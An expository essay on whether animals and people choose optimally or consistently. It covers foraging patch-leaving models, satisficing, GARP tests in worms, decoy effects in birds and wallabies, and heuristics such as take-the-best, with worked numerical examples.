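The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets some minimum requirement instead of looking for the best one. Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, turned this idea into a model of when to leave a patch. Suppose an animal has time t left to forage. It estimates that it will gain energy at rate g₀ if it stays and g₁ if it moves, and moving costs c. It needs at least G in total. For each option, we can ask how far the true rate could fall below the estimate, as a fraction of that estimate, before the animal fails to get what it needs:

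- Staying: 1 − G/(g₀t)
- Moving: 1 − (G + c)/(g₁t)

A satisficing animal picks the option with the larger margin for error. If other patches look better than the current one, staying has the larger margin when

G < c·g₀/(g₁ − g₀).

Suppose the animal has 60 minutes left, gains 4 units a minute where it is, expects 5 a minute elsewhere, and would spend 20 units on the journey. It would gain 240 units by staying and 280 by moving, so a maximizer would move. If the animal needs only 60 units, staying would be enough even if the true rate were 75% below its estimate, compared with 73% for moving, so a satisficer would stay. If it needs 120 units, the margins are 50% for staying and 53% for moving, so a satisficer would move too. The two margins are equal when it needs 80 units.

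Carmel and Ben-Haim reviewed 26 studies. In 19, animals stayed longer than the theorem predicts, which they counted as support for satisficing. Another 4 matched the theorem, and 3 contradicted both models. But 24 of the 26 studies come from Nonacs's survey, so the two papers are explaining mostly the same long stays and can't be treated as independent confirmation of each other.

Their model also applies only if the animals needed little food, and they concede that they could not measure this need. They note that some of the animals had unlimited food, others were at 80–90% of their normal weight, and none died. But an animal that experimenters keep underweight may well have pressing needs. Also, G is the total the animal needs over all the time it has left, so the more time is left, the less the animal can need per minute for the model to apply. In the example, the limit of 80 units over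 an hour is 1.3 units a minute, a third of what the animal is already getting. With ten hours left, the limit would still be 80 units, or only 0.13 units a minute. The model therefore cannot easily explain long stays early in a long day, unless the animal needs almost nothing.

Both explanations imply that well-fed animals should stay longer. In 1993 Alan Kamil and colleagues found that blue jays overstayed even more in empty patches if they had eaten beforehand, which supports both explanations and so can't distinguish between them. A better test would use travel that takes almost no energy. The satisficing condition can't hold when c is zero, so satisficing animals should stop overstaying. But in Nonacs's simulation, animals still benefit from long stays when travel takes no energy, because a new patch is dangerous.

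Such an animal may still be maximizing something. In *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, Nonacs and Dill (1993) argued that satisficing means either just staying alive, which every living animal does, or optimizing under another name. Carmel and Ben-Haim accept that the animal in their model optimizes a trade-off between energy and reliability. But its rule uses no probabilities, so it isn't maximizing expected utility in the usual sense.

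### Rules for leaving

An animal could also use a simple rule like those Green compared, such as leaving after a fixed time without a catch, which biologists call a giving-up-time rule. Hutchinson, Wilke and Todd (2008), in *Patch leaving in humans*, analyzed a fishing game where a player moves between ponds. They calculated that a player using a well-chosen giving-up time catches 88–97% as many fish as one using the best policy, depending on how the fish are spread among the ponds.

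A simple rule that ignores much of the available information can also be safer when a forager misjudges or doesn't know how its food is spread. Counting catches suits ponds with nearly equal numbers of fish, but it achieves only 41% of the maximum where some ponds are much richer than others. The giving-up time that works best in equal ponds achieves 97% of the maximum in these unequal ones.

Starlings seem to ignore all but their most recent journey when deciding when to leave a food patch. In *Starlings exploiting patches*, Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990) kept six starlings in cages where each visit to the feeder required a journey of either 5 or 60 flights between two perches, chosen at random. During a visit, each food item required more hops than the one before. Because the last journey did not predict the next, a bird that maximized its long-term rate of intake would have taken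 the same number of items on every visit. But the starlings took about 0.8 more items after a long journey than after a short one, and earlier journeys had no detectable effect. Pigeons in a 1992 experiment by Alejandro Kacelnik and Ian Todd also responded to their last journey instead of the average.

Hunger after a long flight doesn't explain the starlings' behavior in the first experiment. Cuthill and colleagues tested this by giving six other birds a feeder that supplied one item every five hops and ran out after five items. A rate maximizer should take all five however long the journey, and these birds usually did, regardless of the length of their last journey. A rate maximizer that judges travel time mainly by its latest trip would behave as the birds did in both experiments.

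Such a short memory need not be a defect. Cuthill and colleagues simulated habitats where travel times changed at very different rates, and compared birds that adjust to recent journeys with birds that use the average. Adjusting to recent journeys was less efficient in some habitats but did better overall. In earlier starling experiments, travel time stayed the same throughout a session, so the last travel time was also the average. A bird that remembered only one trip could then match the theorem's prediction perfectly, and an observer might wrongly conclude that it had learned the average for its habitat.

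A rule like this doesn't explain why animals mostly err by staying too long, because it makes them stay too long after long journeys and leave too early after short ones. Poor timing could explain it if animals allow for their own errors, because leaving too early loses more food than leaving too late by the same amount. In the earlier example, travel takes 9 seconds and the best stay is 6 seconds. If the animal always leaves 3 seconds earlier or later than it intends, with equal chances, it loses 6.6% of its best possible intake by aiming for 6 seconds but only 5.0% by aiming for 7.5. But allowing for poor timing explains only modest overstays, and some animals stay several times as long as they should.

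### People at the fishing game

Hutchinson and colleagues had 100 people play the fishing game for 45 minutes and paid them for each fish. Fish appeared at random, but less often as a player emptied the pond, and moving to a new pond took 15 or 25 seconds. Of the 100 players, 96 stayed longer on average than was optimal. Where ponds held nearly equal numbers of fish, the average stay was 168 seconds and the optimal stay was 100. Where the numbers varied widely and travel took 15 seconds, players stayed for 170 seconds when 47 would have been optimal. They caught fish at 72–86% of the best possible rate, depending on the ponds, and would have done better by using a well-chosen giving-up time.

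The players did not adapt their rule to the ponds. They stayed about 19 seconds longer for each fish they caught, even where the ponds were nearly equal and a catch should have encouraged them to leave. The number of fish caught in the current pond, which the screen showed, did not affect when they left once the analysis accounted for other cues. The important cues were the time since the last catch, the wait before that catch, and the total time at the pond. One in five departures came within 4 seconds of a catch, usually after a long wait, as if players felt that leaving empty-handed would waste the time already spent.

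The game had no predators, so danger could explain the long stays only if players were acting out of an old habit. Players might also have stayed because they feared the game would end while they were traveling. Hutchinson and colleagues calculated that this fear would have had only a slight effect unless players thought the game was likely to end within seconds.

Hutchinson and colleagues also considered a different currency: players might have been minimizing the wait for the next fish and ignoring the fish after that. Moving to a fresh pond would then be less attractive, because much of its benefit comes from several quick catches in a row. Without being fitted to the players' behavior, this currency predicts average stays of 133–188 seconds in the four versions of the game, and the actual averages were 168–207. But it also predicts that catches shorten stays in nearly equal ponds, which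 did not happen. And in earlier experiments where the timing of rewards was predictable, long-term maximization fitted people's choices better. Hutchinson and colleagues call their evidence for this currency only suggestive.

### Mice and pigeons

Webb, Steffan and colleagues (2025), in *Foraging animals use dynamic Bayesian updating to model meta-uncertainty in environment representations*, tested simple rules directly against models that estimate rates of reward. Eight mice ran between two spouts at the ends of a track, which was 1 or 4 meters long. A spout offered drops of sugar water less and less often while a mouse stayed, and recovered once the mouse had left. The experimenters varied how quickly the drops became rare from day to day, and in some sessions made their timing much more random. The typical errors in predicting how long a mouse would stay, in seconds, were:

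| Model | Regular drops | Random drops |
|---|---|---|
| Leave after a fixed time | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Leave after a fixed number of drops | 6.6 | 7.0 |
| Leave after a fixed time without a drop | 5.9 | 4.7 |
| Marginal value theorem, true conditions | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Marginal value theorem, fitted conditions | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Bayesian model | Not tested | 3.5 |

In the Bayesian model, the forager begins each visit with an expectation about that day's conditions and updates it as drops arrive. The forager leaves when its estimate of the current rate falls below a threshold.

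The results are strong evidence against the idea that mice leave after a fixed number of drops. That rule predicts longer stays when drops become rare quickly, because the mouse has to wait longer to reach the number, but the mice left sooner. Leaving after a fixed time without a drop can't explain why they stayed longer on the longer track, although this rule predicted their behavior somewhat better when the drops were more random.

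The case for maximization is weaker. With the true conditions, the theorem predicted the mice's stays no better than a fixed time did. It did better only after Webb and colleagues replaced the true conditions with the values that best matched those stays, as if the mice underestimated how quickly the drops would become rare. The Bayesian model also used fitted values. The fitted models could use different values for different conditions, while each simple rule had only one setting per mouse. A fairer comparison would let the simple rules' settings vary by condition too.

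In *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons*, Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues (2026) put pigeons in an arena with two platforms, each with 30 peas in covered holes, and raised one platform, both or neither to 75 centimeters. Six cameras tracked each bird in three dimensions so that a computer could detect its pecks. Their model gives a probability of leaving at every instant, rather than a fixed moment at which a pigeon should leave. That probability depends on how fast the bird is pecking, what it has done on each platform so far, and how hard it is to reach the other one.

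Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues point out that letting a bird revisit two platforms violates an assumption of the marginal value theorem, because the value of moving depends on what the bird has already eaten at the other platform. The experiment therefore can't refute the theorem. The weight of each influence in the model is estimated from the pigeons' behavior, so a good fit would show what affects their decisions but not that they maximize anything. Timing also doesn't explain all the missed food. When only one platform was raised, three of the nine pigeons analyzed had still not visited the raised platform after four sessions, though it held half the food.

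### When a repaired model is evidence

A forager's apparent mistake can turn out to be optimal once the model includes danger, reliability or the wait for the next fish. In *Eight Reasons Why Optimal Foraging Theory Is a Complete Waste of Time*, Pierce and Ollason (1987) argued that such repairs are always possible, because biologists can find a function that any observed behavior maximizes. This resembles Shah's point about the twitching robot. Pierce and Ollason compared the repairs to the extra circles that astronomers once added to the planets' orbits, which predicted the planets' positions well even though the planets don't circle the Earth.

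Pierce and Ollason's example was Cowie's study of great tits, which fitted the theorem only after he allowed for the different amounts of energy the birds used in searching and traveling. They objected that he should then have measured those amounts in an experiment instead of accepting the fit. Replying to the article, the biologists Stephen Stearns and Paul Schmid-Hempel defended optimality models in general but accepted some of its criticisms of foraging research.

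Nonacs and Dill answer that different currencies lead to different predictions, so experiments can reject some currencies. They tested this with ants that could forage in a safe patch or a dangerous one with richer food. Colonies that maximized energy would always prefer the dangerous patch, and colonies that minimized deaths would always prefer the safe one. Colonies that maximized growth would weigh the extra young they could raise against the workers they would lose.

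Nonacs and Dill had separately measured how much colonies grew on each food. The difference in energy between the two patches did not significantly predict how much the ants used the dangerous one, but the difference in expected growth explained 82% of the variation in that use. The ants used both patches equally when the growth from the better food roughly made up for the workers that died.

This is much better evidence of maximization than Cowie's repair, because the growth measurements did not come from the choices they were meant to explain, and two rival currencies failed. Nonacs's account of long stays would pass a similar test if biologists measured how danger changes during a visit and then correctly predicted how long animals stay. For satisficing, they would have to measure how much food an animal needs. If researchers can only infer the missing quantity from the animal's behavior,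 the repaired model describes that behavior but gives no independent reason to think the animal is maximizing anything. That description can still be useful if it predicts new choices, as the fitted mouse models may do.

Even the ants may not have maximized the same currency throughout. Colonies did not grow significantly more on full-strength food than on half-strength food, yet they consistently preferred the full-strength food when neither patch was dangerous. Nonacs and Dill interpret this as maximizing energy. The preference could also fit maximizing growth if full-strength food gave a small growth advantage that the experiment failed to detect, but the results don't show one.

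Nonacs and Dill don't extend their defense to the claim that animals are optimal across all their activities at once. They write that nobody has ever tested that claim, and that ecologists shouldn't try. In their view, a perfectly adapted animal by definition leaves as many offspring as possible, so this can't be used to predict what a real animal will do.

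## Laboratory tests of consistent choice in animals

A foraging model can fail because the biologist chose the wrong currency. Consistency tests avoid this problem because the experimenter doesn't have to guess what the animal is maximizing. Some experimenters look for preference cycles among three options, or for a change in the preference between two options when they add a third. GARP is a stricter test because it also uses amounts and prices.

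### Budgets, prices and GARP

Suppose a shopper spends $8 on fruit on each of two days:

| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 3 oranges |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 3 apples, 2 oranges |

On Monday, $8 would also have bought 4 apples and 2 oranges. If more fruit is better, that basket is better than Tuesday's, so her choice shows that she prefers Monday's basket to Tuesday's. On Tuesday, $8 would also have bought 2 apples and 4 oranges, which is better than Monday's basket, so her choice that day shows that she prefers Tuesday's basket to Monday's. No utility function that puts a higher value on more fruit can fit both choices.

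GARP rules out contradictions like this one, including those that appear only when several choices are linked. Some utility function fits all the choices in a set if and only if the set satisfies GARP. Economists measure how serious the violations are with Afriat's efficiency index, which is 1 when there are none. This shopper scores 7/8, because on each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $7.

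### A worm with 302 neurons

Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, gave this test to a microscopic worm with only 302 neurons. The worms chose between two kinds of bacteria, one of which makes them grow slightly faster. A vacuum clamp held each worm by the middle at the boundary between two streams, each carrying one kind of bacteria, and left the worm's head free to swing between them. Worms swallow by contracting their throats, and electrodes recorded the number of contractions in each stream.

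The contractions served as money. Doubling the density of bacteria in a stream doubles the number each contraction brings in, which halves the price of the food. The worm also can't use the same contraction in both streams. Seven combinations of densities served as seven budgets. Katzen and colleagues tested 203 worms for 12 minutes each. About half of the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with both foods.

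The worms ate more of a food when it was more concentrated. They usually preferred the better food, but when it was dilute enough, they made most of their contractions in the other food's stream. Their average choices did not violate GARP, whether or not they had tried the foods before. A utility function that economists often use to model human shoppers fitted those averages well.

Katzen and colleagues calculated that an animal choosing at random would pass this test 87% of the time. They therefore used their data to predict how the worms would do on a harder test, with 11 budgets, that a random chooser would pass only 6% of the time. They estimated that the worms would pass it at least 98% of the time, but they did not test any worms on those budgets.

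Each worm also faced only one budget, so only the group's average choices could be tested for consistency, not any individual's. Averaging makes the test even easier to pass. If every worm had divided its contractions at random, the averages would have been close to half in each stream whatever the prices, and always spending half the budget on each good never violates GARP. The worms' response to price is better evidence that they weren't choosing at random.

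The worms swallowed at about the same rate in both streams, so what they ate depended on how long their heads spent in each. They swung their heads further towards the food they preferred. Katzen and colleagues propose that some smell-sensitive neurons cut a swing short when the smell of food weakens, while others extend it when the smell grows stronger. They recorded from one type of neuron that responded within seconds when the food changed from better to worse. Its activity didn't match the worms' preferences or the values in the fitted utility function.

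Steering of this kind is enough to satisfy GARP. The shopper contradicted herself by buying fewer apples when they were cheap. A worm can't do the same if the share of its contractions made in a food never falls as that food becomes relatively denser. When one food becomes denser and the other thinner, the worm makes at least as large a share of its contractions in the denser food as before, and each one brings in more. With only two foods, a longer chain of choices can be contradictory only if some pair of choices is. So the worm will satisfy GARP on any set of budgets without remembering its earlier choices or calculating a utility, as would a valve that opened wider as one liquid became richer.

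We also don't know what the worms gain by being consistent. They grow at a rate of 0.50 per day on the better food and 0.43 on the other, so a worm that maximized growth would feed almost entirely from whichever stream was denser. The worms ate a mixture instead, so although their choices fit a utility function, it is apparently not the one a biologist would have predicted. They may benefit from variety or from keeping track of both foods, or they may be unable to steer more precisely.

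### The same worm among three smells

*C. elegans* is much less consistent in other experiments. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* (Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues, 2019) compares 28 options, which were smells and salts at various strengths, in all 378 possible pairs. Each test started with 100–200 worms in the middle of a dish and attractive chemicals near the edge. A drug paralyzed the worms where they arrived, and the experimenters counted them after an hour.

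In more than 85% of cases, the worms preferred the option that attracted them more strongly on its own. But among three smells, they preferred trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. Full cycles like this were rare, occurring in about 3% of the 243 sets of three chemicals that Iwanir and colleagues could classify with confidence.

A third smell could also reverse a preference. When the third spot in the dish held only a neutral liquid, about twice as many worms went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When it held trimethylthiazole, about twice as many went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol, although only about 10% went to the new smell. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It also violates regularity, because adding an option increased the share of worms that chose diacetyl.

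Iwanir and colleagues traced the cycle largely to a single pair of neurons that detects both diacetyl and trimethylthiazole. When diacetyl filled the air, worms moved away from trimethylthiazole, which they would normally approach. Filling the air with trimethylthiazole didn't affect their attraction to diacetyl. Mutant worms without the diacetyl receptor kept approaching trimethylthiazole in both cases.

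These results are consistent with those of the feeding experiment. Choices between amounts of two foods can't reveal a cycle among three kinds of thing, so a worm could pass every two-food GARP test and still choose in a circle among three smells. We also don't know whether the cycle would harm a wild worm, because the chemicals weren't food and their concentrations may have been unlike those in nature.

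### Cycles and decoys in other species

Honeybees sometimes choose in a circle too. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes an experiment with artificial flowers that ranged from short ones with weak sugar water to long ones with strong sugar water. A bee that likes short flowers and strong sugar water could produce a cycle if she ignores small differences in sugar. She would choose the shorter of two similar flowers, but the longest over the shortest because its sugar water is so much stronger. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (Yamada, 2017) describes a study in which some bees violated transitivity but most did not.

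Slime molds, which have no neurons, can change their preference between two foods when an experimenter adds a third. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* contrasts them with colonies of *Temnothorax* ants, which in some situations keep the same preference between two nest sites when a worse one is added. *Available and unavailable decoys in capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) decision-making* cites studies that found decoy effects in honeybees, starlings, hummingbirds and dogs.

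Decoys also affect some wild animals. Jarvis, Banks and colleagues (2026), in *A phantom decoy shifts wild forager decisions in a natural environment*, offered artificial foods to swamp wallabies at 45 places in an Australian forest. Two of the foods were about equally popular. At some sites, the wallabies could also see and smell a better food under a wire mesh lid but couldn't reach it. The unreachable food made them more likely to switch away from the available food that most resembled it. An earlier study of the same species, *To eat, or not to eat*, found only a weak effect of decoys on food choice, in one of two trials.

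When the wallabies could reach all three foods, they seemed to choose at random. They chose the best food least often, though they preferred it to each of the others when offered two foods at a time. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that three options were too many for them to process. This would be a failure to get the best food, unlike a decoy effect that only moves an animal between two equally good options.

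### Hungry birds and decoys

Experimenters can tell people what each option offers, but an animal usually has to learn this by eating. If one set of options provides more food than another, animals that learn from that set will be less hungry when they choose. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik argue in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* that this difference in hunger could explain some of the reported inconsistencies.

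In one experiment, gray jays chose between one raisin 0.3 meters inside a tube and three raisins 0.7 meters inside another, where reaching them was probably riskier. Some of the jays had just made 25 choices between one raisin and three. The others had made 25 choices between two single raisins, and they were more willing to go deep for the three raisins. If the jays' preferences were consistent, their earlier choices should have been irrelevant. But the second group had collected only about 25 raisins each, compared with about 62 in the first group, so they may have had more reason to take a risk.

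To test this explanation, Schuck-Paim and colleagues trained starlings to peck at colored keys. Each color meant a certain amount of food after a certain delay, and a 60-second pause followed every meal:

| Option | Units of food | Delay in seconds | Units per minute, including the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large meal | 5 | 10 | 4.3 |
| Small meal | 2 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Meager decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.9 |

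The slow decoy is worse than the large meal because it offers the same amount of food later. The meager decoy is worse than the small meal because it offers less food after the same delay. If birds judge options by comparing them with one another, the slow decoy should make the large meal more attractive, and the meager decoy should do the same for the small meal. But the slow decoy also supplies about four times as much food per minute as the meager one.

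In the first experiment on preferences, ten starlings chose between the large and small meals with no decoys present. They also received free food in the amount that one decoy or the other would have supplied, and each bird experienced both diets. The starlings preferred the large meal on both diets, but significantly more strongly on the poorer one.

The experimenters then gave twelve other starlings real decoys, and each bird experienced both. For six of them, the experimenters let the decoys affect how much the birds ate. These birds tended to prefer the large meal more strongly when they had trained with the meager decoy, the opposite of what the comparison theory predicts. This difference in preference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but it grew during each session as the gap in food eaten widened, and that growth was statistically significant. For the other six,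 the experimenters added enough food to equalize the two diets, and the decoys had no detectable effect.

Within each diet, the birds also chose between the two meals with and without the decoy on offer, and the decoy had no significant effect in either group. Choices appeared to violate regularity only when Schuck-Paim and colleagues compared different diets. The birds without extra food picked the small meal more often from three options on the richer diet than from two options on the poorer one.

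With only six birds per group, the experiment could have missed a small decoy effect. Still, extra food changed the birds' preferences without any decoy, and the decoys had no detectable effect once the diets were equal. These results are good evidence that hunger was the cause.

Hunger doesn't explain every inconsistent choice. In the smell experiments, Iwanir and colleagues starved all the worms for about the same time before testing them, so differences in diet can't have produced the cycle. Schuck-Paim and colleagues don't claim their explanation covers every case, and they didn't measure how hungry the jays were.

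The starlings weren't maximizing their food intake on either diet, because the large meal always gave them more than twice as much per minute. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that well-fed birds choose the small meal more often because doing so matters less to them. Yamada found a similar effect in six marmosets choosing between pairs of five foods. Of the possible sets of three choices, 15.8% formed a cycle when the monkeys were full and 5.4% when they were hungry, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Each monkey's favorite foods stayed much the same, so Yamada concludes that hunger made the monkeys follow their preferences more reliably. This fits the idea that animals become more consistent when mistakes matter more, though the study was small.

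### Consistent mice and fruit flies

Some animals pass consistency tests. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, kept mice in cages with four water dispensers that identified each mouse. In one series of tests, the dispensers gave different amounts of water, from 6 to 22 microliters. In another, they gave water on different shares of visits, from 20% to 80%. Each mouse made nearly 600 visits in a typical session. The 15 mice showed no violations of transitivity, and in all eight comparisons, adding a worse third option did not significantly change their preference between the other two.

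The options in each series differed in only one respect, so a mouse can rank them correctly just by preferring more water or better odds. Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, experimenters have found violations only when options differ in at least two respects. According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, even slime molds reliably choose the better of two options that differ in a single respect, usually just by moving towards or away from something. In another experiment, *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions*, mice did respond to an irrelevant option, changing how they foraged because of a food they couldn't get.

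*Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive* (Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues, 2017) gave fruit flies a harder test, because potential mates differ in many ways at once. Males chose between females from ten inbred lines, in all 45 possible pairs. On a scale where 1 means that no three lines form a cycle, two sets of males from one strain scored 0.95, males from another strain scored 0.99, and blind males scored 1. The preferences of the two sets from the same strain were only moderately correlated (0.48).

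The females may have produced much of this order. Some lines accepted males much more quickly than others, and this speed was strongly correlated with which females mated (r = 0.81). If each line had its own typical speed, the matings would form a ranking even if the males had no preferences. When Arbuthnott and colleagues adjusted for the differences in speed, the score fell to 0.88. The males probably had preferences too. When they were given a choice between decapitated females, which can't respond, they tended to spend more time near the female from the more popular line in four of five pairings.

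The evidence that these choices were adaptive is weaker. Males' preferences for females from different lines correlated with the number of offspring those lines produced only when Arbuthnott and colleagues excluded one very fertile but unpopular line. After they adjusted for the females' behavior, the preferences did not correlate with the number of offspring.

Each male chose only once, so this is another result about a group. A group's preferences can form a cycle even when every member is consistent. Suppose one animal ranks three foods A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A group can also appear consistent when its members aren't, because their cycles may cancel out. Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, therefore recommend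 measuring how much individuals disagree as well as how many cycles the combined ranking contains. They also cite an analysis of many human and animal data sets in which violations of transitivity were relatively scarce.

### What inconsistency costs

An animal can fail a consistency test and still do well. When rufous hummingbirds chose between two artificial flowers, adding a poorer third flower strengthened their preference for the one that gave more energy (92.0 joules per second, compared with 81.9). This inconsistency improved their choice between the original two, but visits to the third flower, which gave 59.5 joules per second, reduced their energy intake. Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggest that this loss may have caused the change in preference by making the birds hungrier.

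Slime molds are a less convincing example. *Decision-making without a brain* notes that they can solve mazes and build transport networks about as efficient as those designed by engineers. But their preferences were inconsistent in other tasks, so this success doesn't show that the inconsistency was harmless. To find out, experimenters would have to measure what the slime molds gained or lost when their preferences changed.

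Animals can consistently prefer an option that gives them much less food. In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik gave six starlings a choice between a 20% and a 50% chance of food. Whichever option a bird chose, any food came ten seconds later. If it chose the 20% option, the key immediately changed to one of two colors that showed whether food was coming, whereas the new color after the 50% option gave no such information. The birds could not use the information, yet they chose the 20% option 99.9% of the time, giving up 60% of the food they could have had. They kept choosing it even when its chance of food was reduced to 10%.

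The starlings knew what the colors meant. When they could choose between colors directly, they preferred the one that guaranteed food to the ones that meant a 50% chance of food, and they avoided the one that meant no food. In a second experiment, a new group of birds learned the outcome of the 20% option only at the end of the wait. These birds almost always chose the 50% option.

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that starlings don't count time spent waiting for food that they know isn't coming. This would usually be harmless in the wild, where a bird can abandon a chase as soon as it knows the prey will escape. Suppose a successful chase takes ten seconds. If a bird catches one kind of prey 20% of the time but can tell immediately when the prey will escape, it spends ten seconds chasing per catch, because failed chases take no time. If it catches another kind 50% of the time but can't tell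 until the end of the ten seconds, it spends 20 seconds per catch.

But the bird also has to find its prey. If each search takes s seconds, its catches per second with the two kinds of prey are

0.2/(s + 2) and 0.5/(s + 10).

The 20% option gives the higher rate only if the search time s is less than about 3.3 seconds. With the experiment's 25-second gap between trials, the rate from the 50% option would be almost twice as high, even if the birds could abandon hopeless waits. So a bird that had to choose one kind of prey would usually do better with the 50% kind unless prey were very easy to find. Vasconcelos and colleagues predict a preference for the 20% option by assuming that starlings ignore search time when they compare options.

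Their argument is stronger if wild starlings usually meet prey one at a time, as they believe. The bird then only has to decide whether to start a chase, and it loses almost nothing by starting one it can abandon immediately. The experiments offer some support for this. When only one option was available, the starlings responded faster to the 20% option, and the difference in speed accurately predicted what they chose when offered both. A more direct test would let the birds end the wait as soon as they saw the color that meant no food, and measure how much food they got with searches of different lengths.

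## Human heuristics and the measured cost of inconsistency

People also rely on heuristics, which are rules that ignore much of the available information. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that we should judge a heuristic by its ecological rationality, meaning how well it works in the environment where people use it, rather than by whether it leads to consistent choices. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence–correspondence distinction*, describes this as a dispute over whether to judge people by how well they follow rules of consistency or by how well they reach their goals. The coherence argument connects these two standards because it predicts that people who break the rules of consistency will do worse at reaching their goals.

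### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed the take-the-best rule in 1996. It is a way to judge which of two things scores higher on some measure. Suppose you want to know which of two invented cities, Alba and Brenno, has more inhabitants, and you know these facts:

| Cue | Validity | Alba | Brenno |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 95% | No | No |
| Airport | 90% | Yes | No |
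| University | 80% | No | Yes |
| Rail junction | 70% | No | Yes |

A cue's validity is how often it gives the right answer when it distinguishes between two cities. If it gives C right answers and W wrong ones, its validity is C/(C + W). For example, if the city with an airport is larger in 45 of the 50 pairs where only one city has an airport, the airport cue's validity is 90%.

You check the cues in order of validity. Neither city is the capital, so you go on to airports. Alba has one and Brenno doesn't, so you stop and judge that Alba is larger. You never consider the university or the rail junction, though both suggest that Brenno is larger.

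If you had counted cues, you would have picked Brenno by two to one. If you had added up weighted cues, your answer would have depended on the weights. With weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, Alba scores 4 and Brenno 3. With weights of 5, 4, 3 and 2, Alba scores 4 and Brenno 5. Take-the-best always agrees with the weighted sum if each weight is larger than the sum of all later ones. It also agrees if one city does at least as well as the other on every cue and better on at least one.

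Checking cues one by one often gives the same answer as a weighted sum. Gigerenzer's *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality* (2019) reports that Özgür Şimşek examined 51 data sets from fields such as medicine, business and ecology. In half of them, at least 90% of the possible comparisons met a condition that guarantees this agreement.

Gigerenzer's claim that no utility function can represent choices made in this way can hold when several cues vary continuously, but it doesn't hold for yes-or-no cues in a fixed order. Adding up the cues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 reproduces every judgment that take-the-best could give about these cities, so a person who uses the rule here is perfectly consistent without adding anything up.

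Take-the-best also predicts well. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it on 20 data sets with multiple regression, a standard method that estimates the best weight for every cue. They fitted both methods to half of the data and tested them on the other half. Regression did slightly better on the half used for fitting, getting 77% of comparisons right against 75% for take-the-best, but on the other half take-the-best got 71% right and regression 68%. Gigerenzer cites later tests in which take-the-best matched or beat more sophisticated machine-learning methods.

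Some successful rules are simpler still. Experienced managers often assume that a customer who hasn't bought anything for nine months won't come back. In a 2008 study, this rule predicted customers' purchases better than a statistical model that used additional information.

### Bias and variance

To see how ignoring good information can improve a prediction, we can divide the expected squared error into three parts:

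error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much the predictions would change if the forecaster had seen a different sample of data. Noise is the part of the outcome that nobody could predict.

Suppose one investment fund earns 2 percentage points a year more than another on average, but the gap varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 20 points. One investor estimates the gap by averaging n years of past returns. Her estimate has no bias, but it has a variance of 400/n. A second investor ignores the data and assumes that the funds are equally good. He is always wrong by 2 points, so his squared bias is 4, but his variance is zero. A third investor multiplies the average from the data by a fraction between 0 and 1, and happens to choose the best fraction. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for everyone,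 their errors are:

| Years of data | Trust the data | Ignore the data | Best compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 400 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |

With ten years of data, the investor who ignores them does far better than the one who trusts them. The investor who trusts the data needs a century of them to catch up. But ignoring information works only when it is unreliable or the bias is small. If the true gap were 10 points, ignoring the data would produce a squared error of 100, and using ten years of data would be much better.

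Take-the-best gives up accuracy in a similar way. It ignores how the cues are related to one another, so it has little to estimate and its predictions vary little from sample to sample. This helps most when samples are small and the first cue that distinguishes the options usually favors the same option as the rest of the evidence.

The last column of the table illustrates an objection to the idea that less information is better. In Bayesian inference, a reasoner starts with a prior belief and revises it as data arrive. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018), Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love proved that Bayesian inference reduces to two heuristics, take-the-best and simple counting, when the prior is infinitely strong, so that no data can change certain assumptions. Ordinary regression is the other extreme, with no prior assumptions. In all their simulations,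 a prior of intermediate strength did best.

They concluded that if computation is free, it is never optimal to ignore information completely. They attributed the success of heuristics to built-in assumptions that roughly fit the world. For the funds, the best compromise always does better than the alternatives. But with ten years of data, it barely improves on ignoring the data, and the investor can't calculate the right fraction without knowing the gap she is trying to estimate.

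### Equal division

The economist Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize in 1990 for showing how to choose the mix of investments with the best balance of risk and return. He divided his own retirement savings equally among the available funds.

In a 2009 study, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared portfolios that divide money equally with optimized ones. Gigerenzer's *Why Heuristics Work* describes a 2006 version, which tested 12 optimizing methods on seven investment problems, including how to divide money among portfolios from ten American industries. The optimizing methods fitted the previous ten years of data better than equal division did, but none beat it on the measures of later performance.

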